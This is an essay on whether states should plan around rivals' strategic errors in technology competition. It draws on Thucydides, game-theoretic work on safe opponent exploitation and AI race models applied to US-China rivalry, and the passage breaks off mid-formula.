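# Whether states should plan around rivals' strategic mistakes in technology competition

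## The question, its terms and the state of the US-China competition

A state competing with another over a technology has to make assumptions about how its rival will behave. The rival may choose well, or it may spend heavily on the wrong design, drive away its allies or lose years to internal quarrels. A planner who expects such mistakes can adopt a cheaper or bolder plan. Strategists have argued for well over two thousand years about how far a plan should rely on the other side's errors. The question now applies to the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI), in which each government plans with only a partial view of the other's decisions.

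Sparta faced an early version of this question in 432 BC, when its allies complained about Athens, the strongest naval power in Greece, and the Spartans had to decide whether to fight. In *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the Athenian historian Thucydides gives King Archidamus a speech against haste. In the 1914 edition of Richard Crawley's translation, Archidamus reminds the Spartans that they always prepare as if the enemy's "plans are good", and that they should rest their hopes on "the soundness of our provisions" and never on the enemy's blunders. He wanted them to send envoys to Athens, which had offered arbitration, and to keep arming in the meantime. Sthenelaidas, one of that year's magistrates, replied that their injured allies could not wait, and the Spartans voted for war.

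Before the Peloponnesian War began, the Athenian leader Pericles warned his citizens about their own mistakes. He expected Athens to win if it guarded its fleet and walls and attempted no new conquests during the war, but he worried that it might not do so. Thucydides has him say he was "more afraid of our own blunders than of the enemy's devices".

Opper points out in *Thucydides Roundtable, Book I* that Thucydides admitted to making his speakers say what he thought the occasion demanded. Thucydides also knew how the war had ended when he judged Pericles. The line about Athenian blunders is therefore poor evidence that anyone forecast them, and better evidence of what a careful observer concluded after watching the twenty-seven-year war.

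In *Tactical Dispositions*, the fourth chapter of the Chinese classic *The Art of War*, Sun Tzǔ teaches that a good fighter first makes himself impossible to defeat and then waits for the enemy to become beatable. The first depends on him and the second on the enemy, so a commander can ensure that he won't lose but not that he will win. This differs slightly from the advice of Archidamus, who treats the enemy's blunders as a bonus, whereas for Sun Tzǔ victory has to wait for an opening that only the enemy can give. Waiting is much harder to accept for a state that has told itself it must win by a certain year than for one that only wants to stay safe.

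### Two assumptions in one plan

Archidamus worried about what Sparta assumed of its enemy, and Pericles about what Athens assumed of itself. Any plan for a long competition assumes a path for the rival and a path for the state making the plan. The state's own path usually includes some assumed growth, meaning future economic or technical progress that the state builds into its plan. Planners can easily examine one path severely and accept the other without scrutiny.

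The argument about seamanship before the Peloponnesian War, recorded by Thucydides, is a good small example. The Corinthians, allies of Sparta with a navy of their own, told the other allies that a single defeat at sea would probably ruin Athens. If it didn't, they said, the Peloponnesians would have time to practise and would catch up in skill. Their natural courage, which the Athenians could not learn, would then decide the matter. Pericles argued the opposite. The Athenians had been practising since the Persian invasion and had still not perfected seamanship, so a population of farmers, whom Athenian squadrons would keep from training, had no chance. He also listed the Peloponnesians' other defects (little money, slow decisions, a vote for every small state) and said Athens had none of them.

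Neither speech is stupid, but each speaker assumes that his own side can learn or stay calm and that the other side can't, and neither seems to notice the inconsistency. The Corinthians even warn against contempt for an enemy in the same speech.

Neither side's expectations held. Thucydides reports that Sparta had expected to break Athenian power by ravaging the countryside for a few years. Athens did the opposite of what Pericles had advised. Its leaders competed for popularity and launched an expedition to conquer Sicily, and Thucydides judged that the city finally fell through its own internal disorders. By then the Peloponnesians did have a serious navy, because a Persian prince was paying for it.

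Athenian blunders decided the war, but this does not count against Archidamus, because they came too late to help Sparta's original plan. The Sicilian disaster began in 415 BC, some sixteen years after the war did, and it helped Sparta because Sparta was still in the field and had found someone to fund its ships. Nearly every rival errs sooner or later, but a plan that depends on error needs a particular one, or at least one large enough, before the planner's money and patience run out.

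Pericles also deserves some criticism. In a comment on Opper's essay, Neville Morley cites a book by Edith Foster which argues that imperial arrogance made Pericles too optimistic about Athens. The argument has some merit even on a sympathetic reading, because his strategy needed the assembly to show restraint for decades. He could restrain it in person, but he died two and a half years into the war.

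Modern positions on technology competition also combine doubts about a rival with optimism about one's own side. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of American technology policy from December 2026, describes three camps that each give something up for an expected reward. Beijing tries to do without American chips to build its own industry. American hawks give up sales to China, and some of their own speed, to protect a lead. American doves give up tighter controls because they believe a dependent China will be more pliable. Rhodium criticizes all three for giving too little weight to the costs of the course they prefer, a criticism that applies to their assumptions about themselves at least as much as to their assumptions about their rivals.

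### Relying on, preparing for and inducing errors

For planning purposes, a strategic mistake is a choice that leaves a state worse off, by its own goals, than another choice it could have made with what it knew. A planner can take the possibility of such mistakes into account in several different ways.

Suppose two bakeries share a street. The owner of one leases a second oven that she can afford only if the other bakery mismanages itself and closes. She is *relying on errors*, because her plan succeeds only if her rival errs. If she instead keeps her costs at a level she can sustain against a well-run rival, and saves a little money to hire its staff if it fails, she is *preparing for errors*. Her plan works against a competent rival and also lets her benefit from an incompetent one. If she announces that she is about to open three new branches, hoping that her rival will panic and borrow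 too much, she is *inducing errors*, which means acting to make the rival more likely to choose badly.

One can tell whether a plan relies on a rival's mistakes or only prepares for them by asking how much of it would still work if the rival played well. The planner's outlook is no guide, because a pessimist may have a plan that fails if the enemy acts sensibly, while an optimist can hope for blunders without needing any. Holmes applied the two Greek speeches to US policy in this way in *History Can Teach Joe Biden How to Outcompete China* (2021), arguing that Washington should hope for Beijing's blunders and exploit them when they occur, but not depend on an opponent to defeat itself.

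Inducing errors is compatible with either attitude, as Archidamus himself shows. When he invaded Attica, the countryside around Athens, he camped at Acharnae, a district that supplied three thousand of the city's heavy infantry. According to Thucydides, he reasoned that the Acharnians would hardly sit still while an army destroyed their farms, and that they might draw the rest of the citizens into a land battle that suited Sparta. The plan came fairly close to working. The Acharnians clamoured to march out and the city turned on Pericles, who, Thucydides says, refused to call an assembly because he feared what an angry debate would decide. No army came out, and the Peloponnesians moved on to ravage other districts.

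King Archidamus had told Sparta not to count on the enemy's blunders, yet at Acharnae he tried to provoke one by drawing the Athenians out to fight. This was consistent with his advice, because he had also worked out what he would gain if they stayed behind their walls. He could ravage the plain more boldly in later years, and the Acharnians, having lost their own property, would be less willing to fight for anyone else's. He therefore lost little when Pericles refused battle. If he had staked the whole campaign on a battle there, he would have been relying on the error as well as trying to induce it.

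### What counts as a mistake

Much that looks like a rival's mistake from outside is something else, and a planner who mislabels it will expect the wrong thing next.

Some of a rival's setbacks come from bad luck rather than mistakes. In Thucydides, Archidamus separates the two, saying that Spartans learn to assume their enemies' plans are much like their own and to accept that no one can calculate chance. The plague that killed Pericles was bad luck. The Spartans could not learn from it how well Athenians made decisions, and they had no reason to expect another. The definition ends with "with what it knew" for the same reason, because the outcome of a choice doesn't prove whether the choice was sound.

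A structural weakness is a lasting condition that a rival cannot quickly fix by choosing differently, such as the Peloponnesians' lack of money in 432 BC. In some respects it is safer to plan around than a mistake, because it will probably still exist next year. But the rival generally knows about it too and works to overcome it, as the Peloponnesians did with Persian silver. The distinction between weaknesses and mistakes also becomes less clear over time, because many weaknesses result from past choices.

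A rival's choice is easiest to mistake for an error when the observer has misread the goals it serves. In the Brookings Institution podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, Hass, Chan and Edelman (2026) describe two countries with rather different goals. American laboratories are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any mental task that a human can, while Chinese policy aims mainly to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. An American who assumes that everyone is pursuing AGI will think China is wasting effort on applications. A Chinese planner could just as easily see a bubble in the trillion dollars or more that American companies may spend on computing infrastructure in 2027. Either might be right, but neither can show it without first asking what the other side was trying to do.

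Real cases mix these together. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese developers to both the constraints on their industry and Beijing's policy, so their behaviour reflects both weakness and preference. Even in hindsight, it isn't always clear which choice was the mistake. Thucydides lists the Sicilian expedition among Athens's blunders, but he blames its failure less on misjudging the enemy's strength than on the politicians at home, who quarrelled over the leadership and neglected the force they had sent.

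Mistakes are also easier to see in some countries than in others, so a count of visible errors would tend to understate those of the side that hides them better. In a 2021 tally of both sides' errors, Holmes remarked that open societies criticise themselves in public, while Beijing discloses as little as it can and projects an exaggerated image of competence. He still gave the advantage to the United States, mainly because of what he called China's diplomatic malpractice.

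### Terms from game theory and from the AI industry

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes Archidamus's advice more precise. Rock-paper-scissors, played for a dollar a round, illustrates the three terms needed to start.

The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. An *equilibrium strategy* belongs to a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Here, it means that each player throws each shape at random a third of the time. A *worst-case guarantee* is the lowest average result a strategy can yield, whatever the opponent does. For the random player, it is zero. Someone who always throws paper will beat an opponent who always throws rock, but her guarantee is a loss of a dollar a round, because the opponent may switch to scissors. Preparing as if the enemy's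 plans were good amounts to caring about the guarantee. Competition between states is seldom strictly zero-sum, since both can benefit from a new medicine and both can suffer from an accident.

*Compute* is the processing capacity available for training and running AI models. It comes from advanced chips, which a developer can own or rent in someone else's data centre. *Export controls* are legal limits on selling specified goods, such as those chips, to specified countries or users. In November, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule that extends them to some chip rentals (BIS, 2026).

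An *open-weight model* is an AI model whose parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, are available for anyone to download. Users can then run and adapt the model themselves, whereas with a closed model they send requests to the company and get answers back. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models whose makers also release the training data and code, which are needed to rebuild a model from scratch. Edelman, in the Brookings discussion, compares a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to having the recipe, which is slightly too generous to open weights because they don't include that data and code.

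### The United States and China in December 2026

American companies have the strongest publicly available models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model trailed them by 93 days on 3 December, but notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The American advantage in compute is larger. Rhodium Group projects that in 2027 the compute installed in the United States will be about seven times what Chinese firms can use if Washington takes a transactional line with Beijing, and twelve times if it enforces its controls strictly. China has more spare electricity and is adding more. Officials and state media describe the gap to suit themselves. In a clip that Hass played in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "trailing substantially", while in October China Daily's *China narrowing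 AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in model performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The value of a lead of months depends largely on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, at the extreme without human help. Rhodium judges that the fully autonomous version is not yet possible but may be near. American policy camps disagree over whether it might give the leader a decisive advantage or have effects that spread out over years, leaving the follower time to catch up.

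## What game theory says about counting on an opponent's errors

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann supplied something close to a proof of King Archidamus's advice, though only for zero-sum games with two players and a finite number of choices.

Suppose Ann and Bob play rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round, and Ann has to announce in advance how often she will throw each shape, though not which shape comes next. Bob can then pick the reply that hurts her most, so she does best to announce the strategy whose worst result is least bad. Now let Bob make the announcement and Ann the reply. Going second looks like an advantage, but von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it is worth nothing on average, as long as both players may randomise. If u(x, y) stands for Ann's average winnings when she uses strategy x and Bob uses strategy y, then

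max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)]

The left side is what Ann can secure when she announces first, and the right side is what she can get when Bob does. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) call this shared number the *value of the game* and measure a strategy's *exploitability* by how far its worst result falls below that value. Rock-paper-scissors has a value of zero, and always throwing paper has an exploitability of one dollar.

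In such a game, Ann doesn't need to predict how Bob will play. If she plays an equilibrium strategy, she gets at least the value of the game on average, however well or badly Bob plays, and even if he knows her strategy in advance.

A player who sticks to the equilibrium strategy gives up winnings against a predictable opponent. In *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sun (2016) imagine an opponent who has thrown rock in each of the first thousand rounds. If he does the same for another thousand, a player who switches to paper wins a thousand dollars, while one who keeps to the equilibrium strategy of throwing at random roughly breaks even. Contests between rock-paper-scissors programs also reward exploiting predictable opponents. According to *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, an essay on LessWrong (a forum about reasoning and AI),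 the top programs win close to 80 percent of their matches, which no program can do by throwing at random.

Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, however. In poker, some blunders lose money to an equilibrium player who isn't looking for them, as a lecturer explains in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Game Theory*. So how much one gives up by being as cautious as Archidamus depends on the game, because a sound plan automatically yields part of the profit from an enemy's blunders in some contests but none in others.

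### How likely the error has to be

Most planners have an opinion about their rival, and they need to know how confident they must be before acting on it. Suppose a state can choose between two plans for its chip industry. The robust plan funds several designs. It yields 4, in whatever units the state cares about, if the rival runs its own programme competently, and 6 if the rival errs. The bet puts everything into one design that succeeds only if the rival errs, and it yields 10 if that happens and 0 otherwise.

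If the rival errs with probability q, the robust plan yields 4 + 2q on average and the bet yields 10q. These are equal when q = 1/2, so the bet is better only if the rival is more likely than not to err.

The bet yields 4 less than the robust plan against a competent rival and 4 more against an erring one, so the break-even probability of error is 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5. If the robust plan yielded 4 in either case, the bet's extra gain against an erring rival would be 6 and the break-even probability would fall to 0.4. A state that has prepared to benefit from its rival's errors therefore has less reason to rely on them.

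A planner can compare strategies by their average payoff without knowing q. Ganzfried and Sun prove that a strategy's average payoff against a range of beliefs about the opponent equals its payoff against the mean of those beliefs, so a planner who thinks 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely should act as if q were 0.5. This result applies only to averages, so a government that could not survive a payoff of 0 has good reason to demand better than break-even odds.

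Such a government might put only a quarter of its resources on the bet. If payoffs scale in proportion, it gets three quarters of 4 plus a quarter of 0, which is 3, against a competent rival. Against an erring rival it gets three quarters of 6 plus a quarter of 10, which is 7. Compared with the robust plan it has given up one unit of guarantee for one unit of possible gain, and the break-even probability is still one half. (Real programmes seldom divide this neatly. A quarter of a chip factory makes no chips.)

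So far we have assumed that q, the probability that the rival errs, is fixed. But rivals read each other's budgets, and a large visible bet on their failure gives them a reason to be careful. The table compares a rival that errs with probability 0.6 whatever the state does with one whose probability of error starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.1 for every quarter of the state's resources spent on the bet.

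| Share on the bet | Payoff, competent rival | Payoff, erring rival | Average if the rival ignores the bet | Average if the rival reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| A quarter | 3 | 7 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Half | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| All | 0 | 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The state should bet everything against the oblivious rival and nothing against the attentive one. The attentive rival's initial chance of error is above the break-even point, but betting on the error makes it less likely. If the rival reacts half as strongly, the best stake is an eighth of the state's resources, which improves the average outcome by less than 1 percent. If the rival sees the bet and stops making errors altogether, the state is left with 3 if it staked a quarter of its resources and with nothing if it staked everything.

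### When the plan also needs one's own growth

The bet above depended only on the rival's failure. Many plans for a long competition also depend on the state's own economy growing as assumed, perhaps to pay for the second decade of the programme. If that growth has a probability of 0.7, the rival's failure has a probability of 0.5, and the two are independent, a plan that needs both succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The plan therefore fails about two times in three, even though neither assumption looks reckless by itself.

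The assumption about the state's own growth, which few officials would bother to question, also changes the comparison with the robust plan. If the bet yields 10 only when that growth occurs and the rival errs, and the robust plan doesn't depend on growth, the bet is worth 7q on average and the break-even probability of the rival's error rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the state's growth comes from technical progress that the rival can use too, such as published research or models that anyone can download, then the state tends to grow in the same years that its rival is less likely to fail. Suppose the chance of rival failure is only 0.4 when the state's own growth arrives. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If the rival still fails half the time overall, its chance of failure is about 0.73 when the state's growth has not arrived and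 the state cannot take advantage of the failure.

The dependence can also help. If a failing rival loses engineers and customers to the state, growth and rival failure tend to occur together, and if the probability of failure given growth is 0.6, the probability of both is 0.42. A planner can't tell which case applies from separate forecasts of growth and rival failure, even if both are accurate.

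### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A break-even calculation is only as reliable as its estimate of the rival. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) worried that many programs that model their opponents could do arbitrarily badly against an opponent they failed to model. They proposed limiting the losses with *ε-safe* strategies, whose worst result falls short of the value of the game by no more than a chosen amount ε. They also let a player vary ε from round to round. But Jeary and Turrini point out that the safety proof for that procedure holds only over infinitely many rounds, so it is of little use in a competition with a deadline.

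*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) proved that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent without putting the value of the game at risk, although Ganzfried and Sandholm had once conjectured otherwise. According to Jeary and Turrini, the method depends on *gifts*. Bob gives Ann a gift when he plays a strategy that is not a best response to one of her equilibrium strategies, so that she earns more than the value of the game by playing that equilibrium strategy.

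Rock-paper-scissors offers no gifts. Against its only equilibrium strategy, rock, paper and scissors all earn zero on average, so every throw is a best response. An opponent who throws rock a thousand times in a row is making a huge mistake by ordinary standards, but the equilibrium player gains nothing from it on average. A strictly safe player must still keep randomising equally among the three throws indefinitely.

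If the game had a fourth throw, string, which lost a dollar to each of the other three, sensible players would never use it, and the equilibrium strategy would not change. If Bob threw string anyway, Ann would earn a dollar more than the value of the game and could then start to exploit him safely.

1. Ann works out an equilibrium strategy and the value of the game, and she starts a tally at zero.
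2. Before each round she finds the strategy that would gain most from Bob's apparent habits, and calculates its exploitability. If her tally is at least that large, she plays it. If not, she plays the equilibrium strategy.
3. After the round she adds to the tally the average result of her strategy against what Bob did, minus the value of the game. The tally shrinks if this number is negative.

After Bob's string the tally is 1. Always throwing paper has an exploitability of 1, so Ann can try it for one round. If Bob throws rock, she wins and the tally rises to 2. If he throws scissors, she loses, the tally returns to zero and she goes back to randomising, with the same guarantee as if she had never tried. She never risks more than the tally, which counts what Bob has already given her, so it never becomes negative and her expected total never falls below what equilibrium play guarantees.

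The tally counts expected winnings rather than cash, so a lucky card adds nothing to it. Where Ann can't tell how Bob would have played, she also has to assume he would have played well. A government following the rule would have to count its gains the same way. An earthquake that flattens the rival's factories is luck, like the plague in Athens, and does not count as a gift the government can risk. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method also rules out the most common kind of strategic optimism, in which a planner has noticed a habit that looks exploitable but has not yet gained anything from it.

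### Hedging a model of the rival

A planner with a good model of the rival may not want to wait for the rival to make mistakes. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) looked for a way to use such a model without trusting it completely. They had found that poker strategies designed as best responses to models of particular opponents beat those opponents but mostly lost to the others.

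Johanson and colleagues give the example of a player who knows an old version of a poker program and is about to face a new one. She expects the new version to play 75 percent of hands exactly as before and has no idea how it will play the other 25 percent. They represent her uncertainty with a modified game. Before each hand, a hidden coin flip determines whether the opponent must follow her model of it (the old version), which happens with probability p, or may play anything it likes. Her equilibrium strategy in this modified game is her *restricted Nash response*. When p is 0, it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and when p is 1, it is a best response to the model. They proved that for every p above 0, no strategy that is equally or less exploitable does better against the model.

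For example, suppose Ann plays rock-paper-scissors against Bob. She believes with probability p that he will throw rock no matter what, and otherwise expects him to find the best reply to whatever she does.

- If p is below one third, she should ignore her suspicion and throw each shape a third of the time.
- If p is between one third and two thirds, she should throw paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, and never scissors. This earns 67 cents a round if Bob does throw rock, and loses 33 cents at worst.
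- If p is above two thirds, she should always throw paper, which earns a dollar or loses one.

The middle strategy achieves two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the risk. Johanson and colleagues found similarly favourable trade-offs in poker, where strategies that gained slightly less from an opponent's errors were much harder to exploit.

Ann would get a different answer if she averaged her model of Bob with the equilibrium strategy and played her best response to the result. The average contains too much rock for any p above zero, so she would always throw paper. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, explain that the answers differ because the free opponent in a restricted Nash response knows that the player is trying to exploit the model, and adjusts. Planners who treat "the rival might be competent" as one scenario with a fixed script make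 the cruder, averaged calculation, because a competent rival would anticipate their plan and adjust to it.

The method protects a planner only to the extent that she doubts her prediction of her opponent. At 75 percent confidence in Johanson and colleagues' example, Ann always plays paper and risks losing a full dollar. If she were overconfident about Bob, the hidden coin would not protect her from that loss.

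Ganzfried and Sun think the method is instead too cautious. They argue that a planner whose model is roughly right has little reason to prepare for a perfect counter-strategy. They show that small errors in the model have little effect. In rock-paper-scissors for a dollar, misjudging each of Bob's probabilities by less than 0.01 changes the average result by less than three cents. This is a fair point about static opponents, but they also list several ways a model can be badly wrong. The opponent may have improved, or may have played badly on purpose to invite an attack. He may also have looked timid for a while by chance, and once he notices his reputation, he has good reason to become bold.

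### Extensions since 2022

Recent work has mostly dealt with games too large to solve exactly. In *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, Liu and colleagues (2022) developed a search method that adjusts during play as its model of the opponent changes, and they proved an upper limit on how much an opponent could exploit it. Earlier methods had to recompute the whole game each time the model changed.

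A more basic difficulty is that two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, so nobody has an exact equilibrium strategy for it or an exact value to protect. Jeary and Turrini address this by replacing the value of the game with the worst result of the player's existing strategy, and they measure gifts against that baseline. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) uses a similar standard, called *adaptation safety*, under which a player who adapts to an opponent must not become more exploitable by doing so. Such a standard is more useful to governments than the original one, because no state has an equilibrium strategy for competing with another, but its officials can ask whether an opportunistic venture would leave it more exposed than it already is.

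Programs for large games typically search a few moves ahead and assume perfect play after that, so they can't exploit errors that come later. Milec and colleagues' program keeps using its model of the opponent past that point, and in tests it more than doubled its gains against opponents who erred late. The Sicilian expedition was a late error. To exploit such a mistake, a planner has to predict the rival's behavior over a much longer period, which makes the model less reliable.

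The program in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses a model of its opponent to propose a strategy, then calculates, without the model, the most that strategy could lose to a perfect opponent. It discards the strategy if that loss exceeds a fixed limit. A mistaken model can therefore reduce the program's profit but can't make it lose more than the limit. Against an opponent who played badly as bait and then began exploiting it, the program lost 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 for the same system without a limit.

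Governments could adopt this sequence fairly easily. Analysts who believe a rival is making a mistake can propose a venture, and a second group can then estimate the losses from its failure, assuming the analysts are wrong about the rival.

### Two opposed habits of thought

The mathematics leaves room for disagreement about temperament, and two essays on LessWrong represent the opposite sides of it well.

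*The enemy gets the last hit* argues that a calculation should always end on the opponent's move. Improving chess players often break this rule. A player works out that his rook will give check, the king will have to move, and he can then take a bishop. He is correct so far, but he stops before considering the opponent's reply. Similarly, after a security team finds and patches a hole, someone has to attack the patch. The enemy may not be a person. A city that builds a flood barrier has to check where the water will go instead. The essay suggests that people skip this last step partly because working out the enemy's reply is often harder than working out their own move.

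In *Try, even if they have you cold*, a writer called WalterL describes the opposite mistake, which is assuming that an opponent will make no errors. He argues that "smart people try things less often than they should" because they imagine a foolproof countermeasure and give up before anyone has used it. According to the summary in PulseAugur's *AI and humans succeed by taking action despite potential adversarial interference*, his examples include the chess program Stockfish, Netflix's early business and personal investments. Netflix is weak evidence, since companies that tried and lost to a well-placed incumbent seldom appear in essays about trying. Still, the habit he describes is real, because planners can always imagine a perfect opponent without the budget constraints that real opponents face.

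The disagreement is largely about how much a planner loses when an attempt fails. If an attempt uses up 1 point whatever happens and wins 20 when the opponent misses the right reply, it is worth making when the chance of a miss exceeds 5 percent. A planner who assumes a perfect reply will never make the attempt and will lose a good deal over a career. If failure loses 20 points instead, the same attempt needs better than even odds. *The enemy gets the last hit* concedes a version of this point when it says that finding and fixing problems as they appear works if every problem is recoverable. Archidamus's camp at Acharnae passes both tests, because he tried to provoke a blunder without depending on one.

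Both essays can also mislead in an arms competition, where a state may not know beforehand whether it could recover from a failure. WalterL's advice suits a laboratory choosing experiments much better than it suits a government deciding whether to let an alliance lapse because its rival looks weak.

### Known payoffs, many rounds and opposed interests

States differ from poker players in ways that damage some of these results much more than others.

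In a zero-sum game, each player knows what the other wants, because one player's gains are the other's losses. But Ganzfried notes in *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) that an opponent who looks irrational may simply have a different view of the payoffs, as when an attacker values a target more than the defender thinks he should. American and Chinese planners face this problem because their goals for AI differ. Without agreed payoffs, nobody can say whether a given Chinese or American decision was a mistake that helped the other side, so there is nothing to enter in Ganzfried and Sandholm's tally of such gifts. A worst-case guarantee is more robust, since a planner who prepares for an opponent bent on hurting her needs to know only her own payoffs. Even those can be unclear; the value of a few months' lead in AI, for example, is disputed.

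Repetition is a harder requirement to meet. Li and Huang estimate that it takes on the order of a thousand observations to confirm that an opponent chooses some action 28 percent of the time rather than the 10 percent expected in equilibrium play. Even 800 hands of their small poker game provided only tens of observations for each kind of situation. Washington and Beijing will not make a thousand comparable decisions about AI strategy this decade, and either may change its leaders or its methods in between. The rule of risking only what an opponent's earlier errors have yielded also doesn't help in a contest that happens once, because there are no earlier errors to draw on. The break-even calculation doesn't need repetition, but a state that gambles only once can't count on getting the average result. Some parts of the competition do repeat, such as model releases and export licences, and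 there a government can learn a rival's habits while the stakes are small.

The last assumption, that the players' interests are strictly opposed, fails most seriously, because the minimax theorem doesn't apply without it. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also gives the best worst-case guarantee. Ganzfried points out that this no longer holds once the players share some interests or a third player joins, as allies and companies do in the AI competition. An equilibrium strategy can then be disastrous if the other players don't follow theirs, while the strategy with the best guarantee can be far too conservative.

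He illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head for a one-lane bridge. If both swerve, each gets 0. If one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither does, each loses 10. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each swerves 90 percent of the time and loses 0.1 on average. But that strategy loses an average of 1.9 against a driver who never swerves, while always swerving never loses more than 1.

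Ganzfried's own proposal, *safe equilibrium*, has the planner assign a probability to the opponent doing whatever hurts her most, and assume self-interested play otherwise. In Chicken, she should keep the equilibrium mixture if that probability is below 10 percent and always swerve if it is above. This reverses the usual argument, illustrated by the chip example, that a higher chance of error by a rival makes a bold plan more attractive. In Chicken, a modest chance that the other driver will behave recklessly is a reason to swerve, because his worst mistake wrecks both cars.

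## Technology races in which a rival's error harms both sides

States racing to develop a dangerous technology can both lose, as in the game of Chicken. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that genetic sequencing suggests the virus behind the 1977–78 influenza epidemic came from a research laboratory. An epidemic that starts with a laboratory leak in one country can spread to others. The race is therefore not zero-sum, and a state that hopes for its rival's mistakes needs to know whom they would harm.

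### Who pays for an error

A failed investment mainly hurts the state that made it. If a government spends ten billion dollars on a chip design that never works, its rival loses nothing directly and gains some time. But both sides can also end up wasting resources. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz considers what might happen if the United States raced to build AI that would let it dominate the world, but such an advantage was impossible to get. China might respond with a matching programme. Both countries could then be better armed but no safer, in a stand-off like the Cold War.

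A rival that skips safety tests to deploy an AI system a month early gets the benefit of the extra month, but other countries share the risk of an accident. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a less visible problem, which arises even if nobody skips a test. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI systems before the next replaces it, so they can do less safety research with it.

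A state that misreads its rival can also hurt both sides by acting on its mistake. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped that the Americans would give up the race and make concessions. Instead the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. When the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the Americans had built more than a thousand, so Khrushchev's successful deception left his own country worse off.

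### A race in which carelessness helps a team win

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster hits every team, although only the winner's safety level affects its likelihood.

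A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. The team doesn't care which team succeeds when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because the team's own success replaces its rival's. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/2. The team stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(2e). With n teams, n replaces the 2, so adding teams makes the race less safe.

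The safety level follows a different formula if each team knows only its own capability, or if both capabilities are public. When both are public, only the leader's margin Δ matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, the highest level at which the follower gains nothing by cutting precautions to overtake the leader. The table gives the results for two teams when µ lies between e and 2e.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
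|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/2e | 1 − µ/2e | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | c/(1 + e) | 1 − 2µ/[3(1 + e)] | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | Δ/e, at most 1 | 1 − µ/3e + (µ − e)³/(3eµ²) | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Their formulas only partly support this. Knowing nothing about capabilities is never more dangerous than knowing something, but in the last column, teams that know each other's capabilities as well as their own are safer than teams that know only their own.

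The formula for public information can also show whether a state benefits when its rival wastes money. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. The leader's average payoff is 0.8. The leader's success is worth half as much to the follower, so the follower's average payoff is 0.4.

If the follower wastes 0.1 of its capability, the lead grows to 0.5 and the leader can adopt complete safety and still stay ahead. The leader's payoff rises to 1 and the follower's to 0.5, so the follower gains from its own blunder. If the leader wastes 0.2 instead, its lead halves, it lowers its safety level to 0.4 to stay ahead, and both payoffs halve. If it wastes 0.4, the two are level, so neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain. The follower benefits from the leader's blunder only if the leader wastes more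 than 0.6, which gives the follower a comfortable lead of its own.

A wider gap isn't always safer, however. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile holds off on using a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier dynamic model by Stafford's group, a wider gap raised the risk when enmity was high.

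### Luck, secrecy and visible progress

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the higher score always wins, which makes every small advantage worth a large risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores, state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

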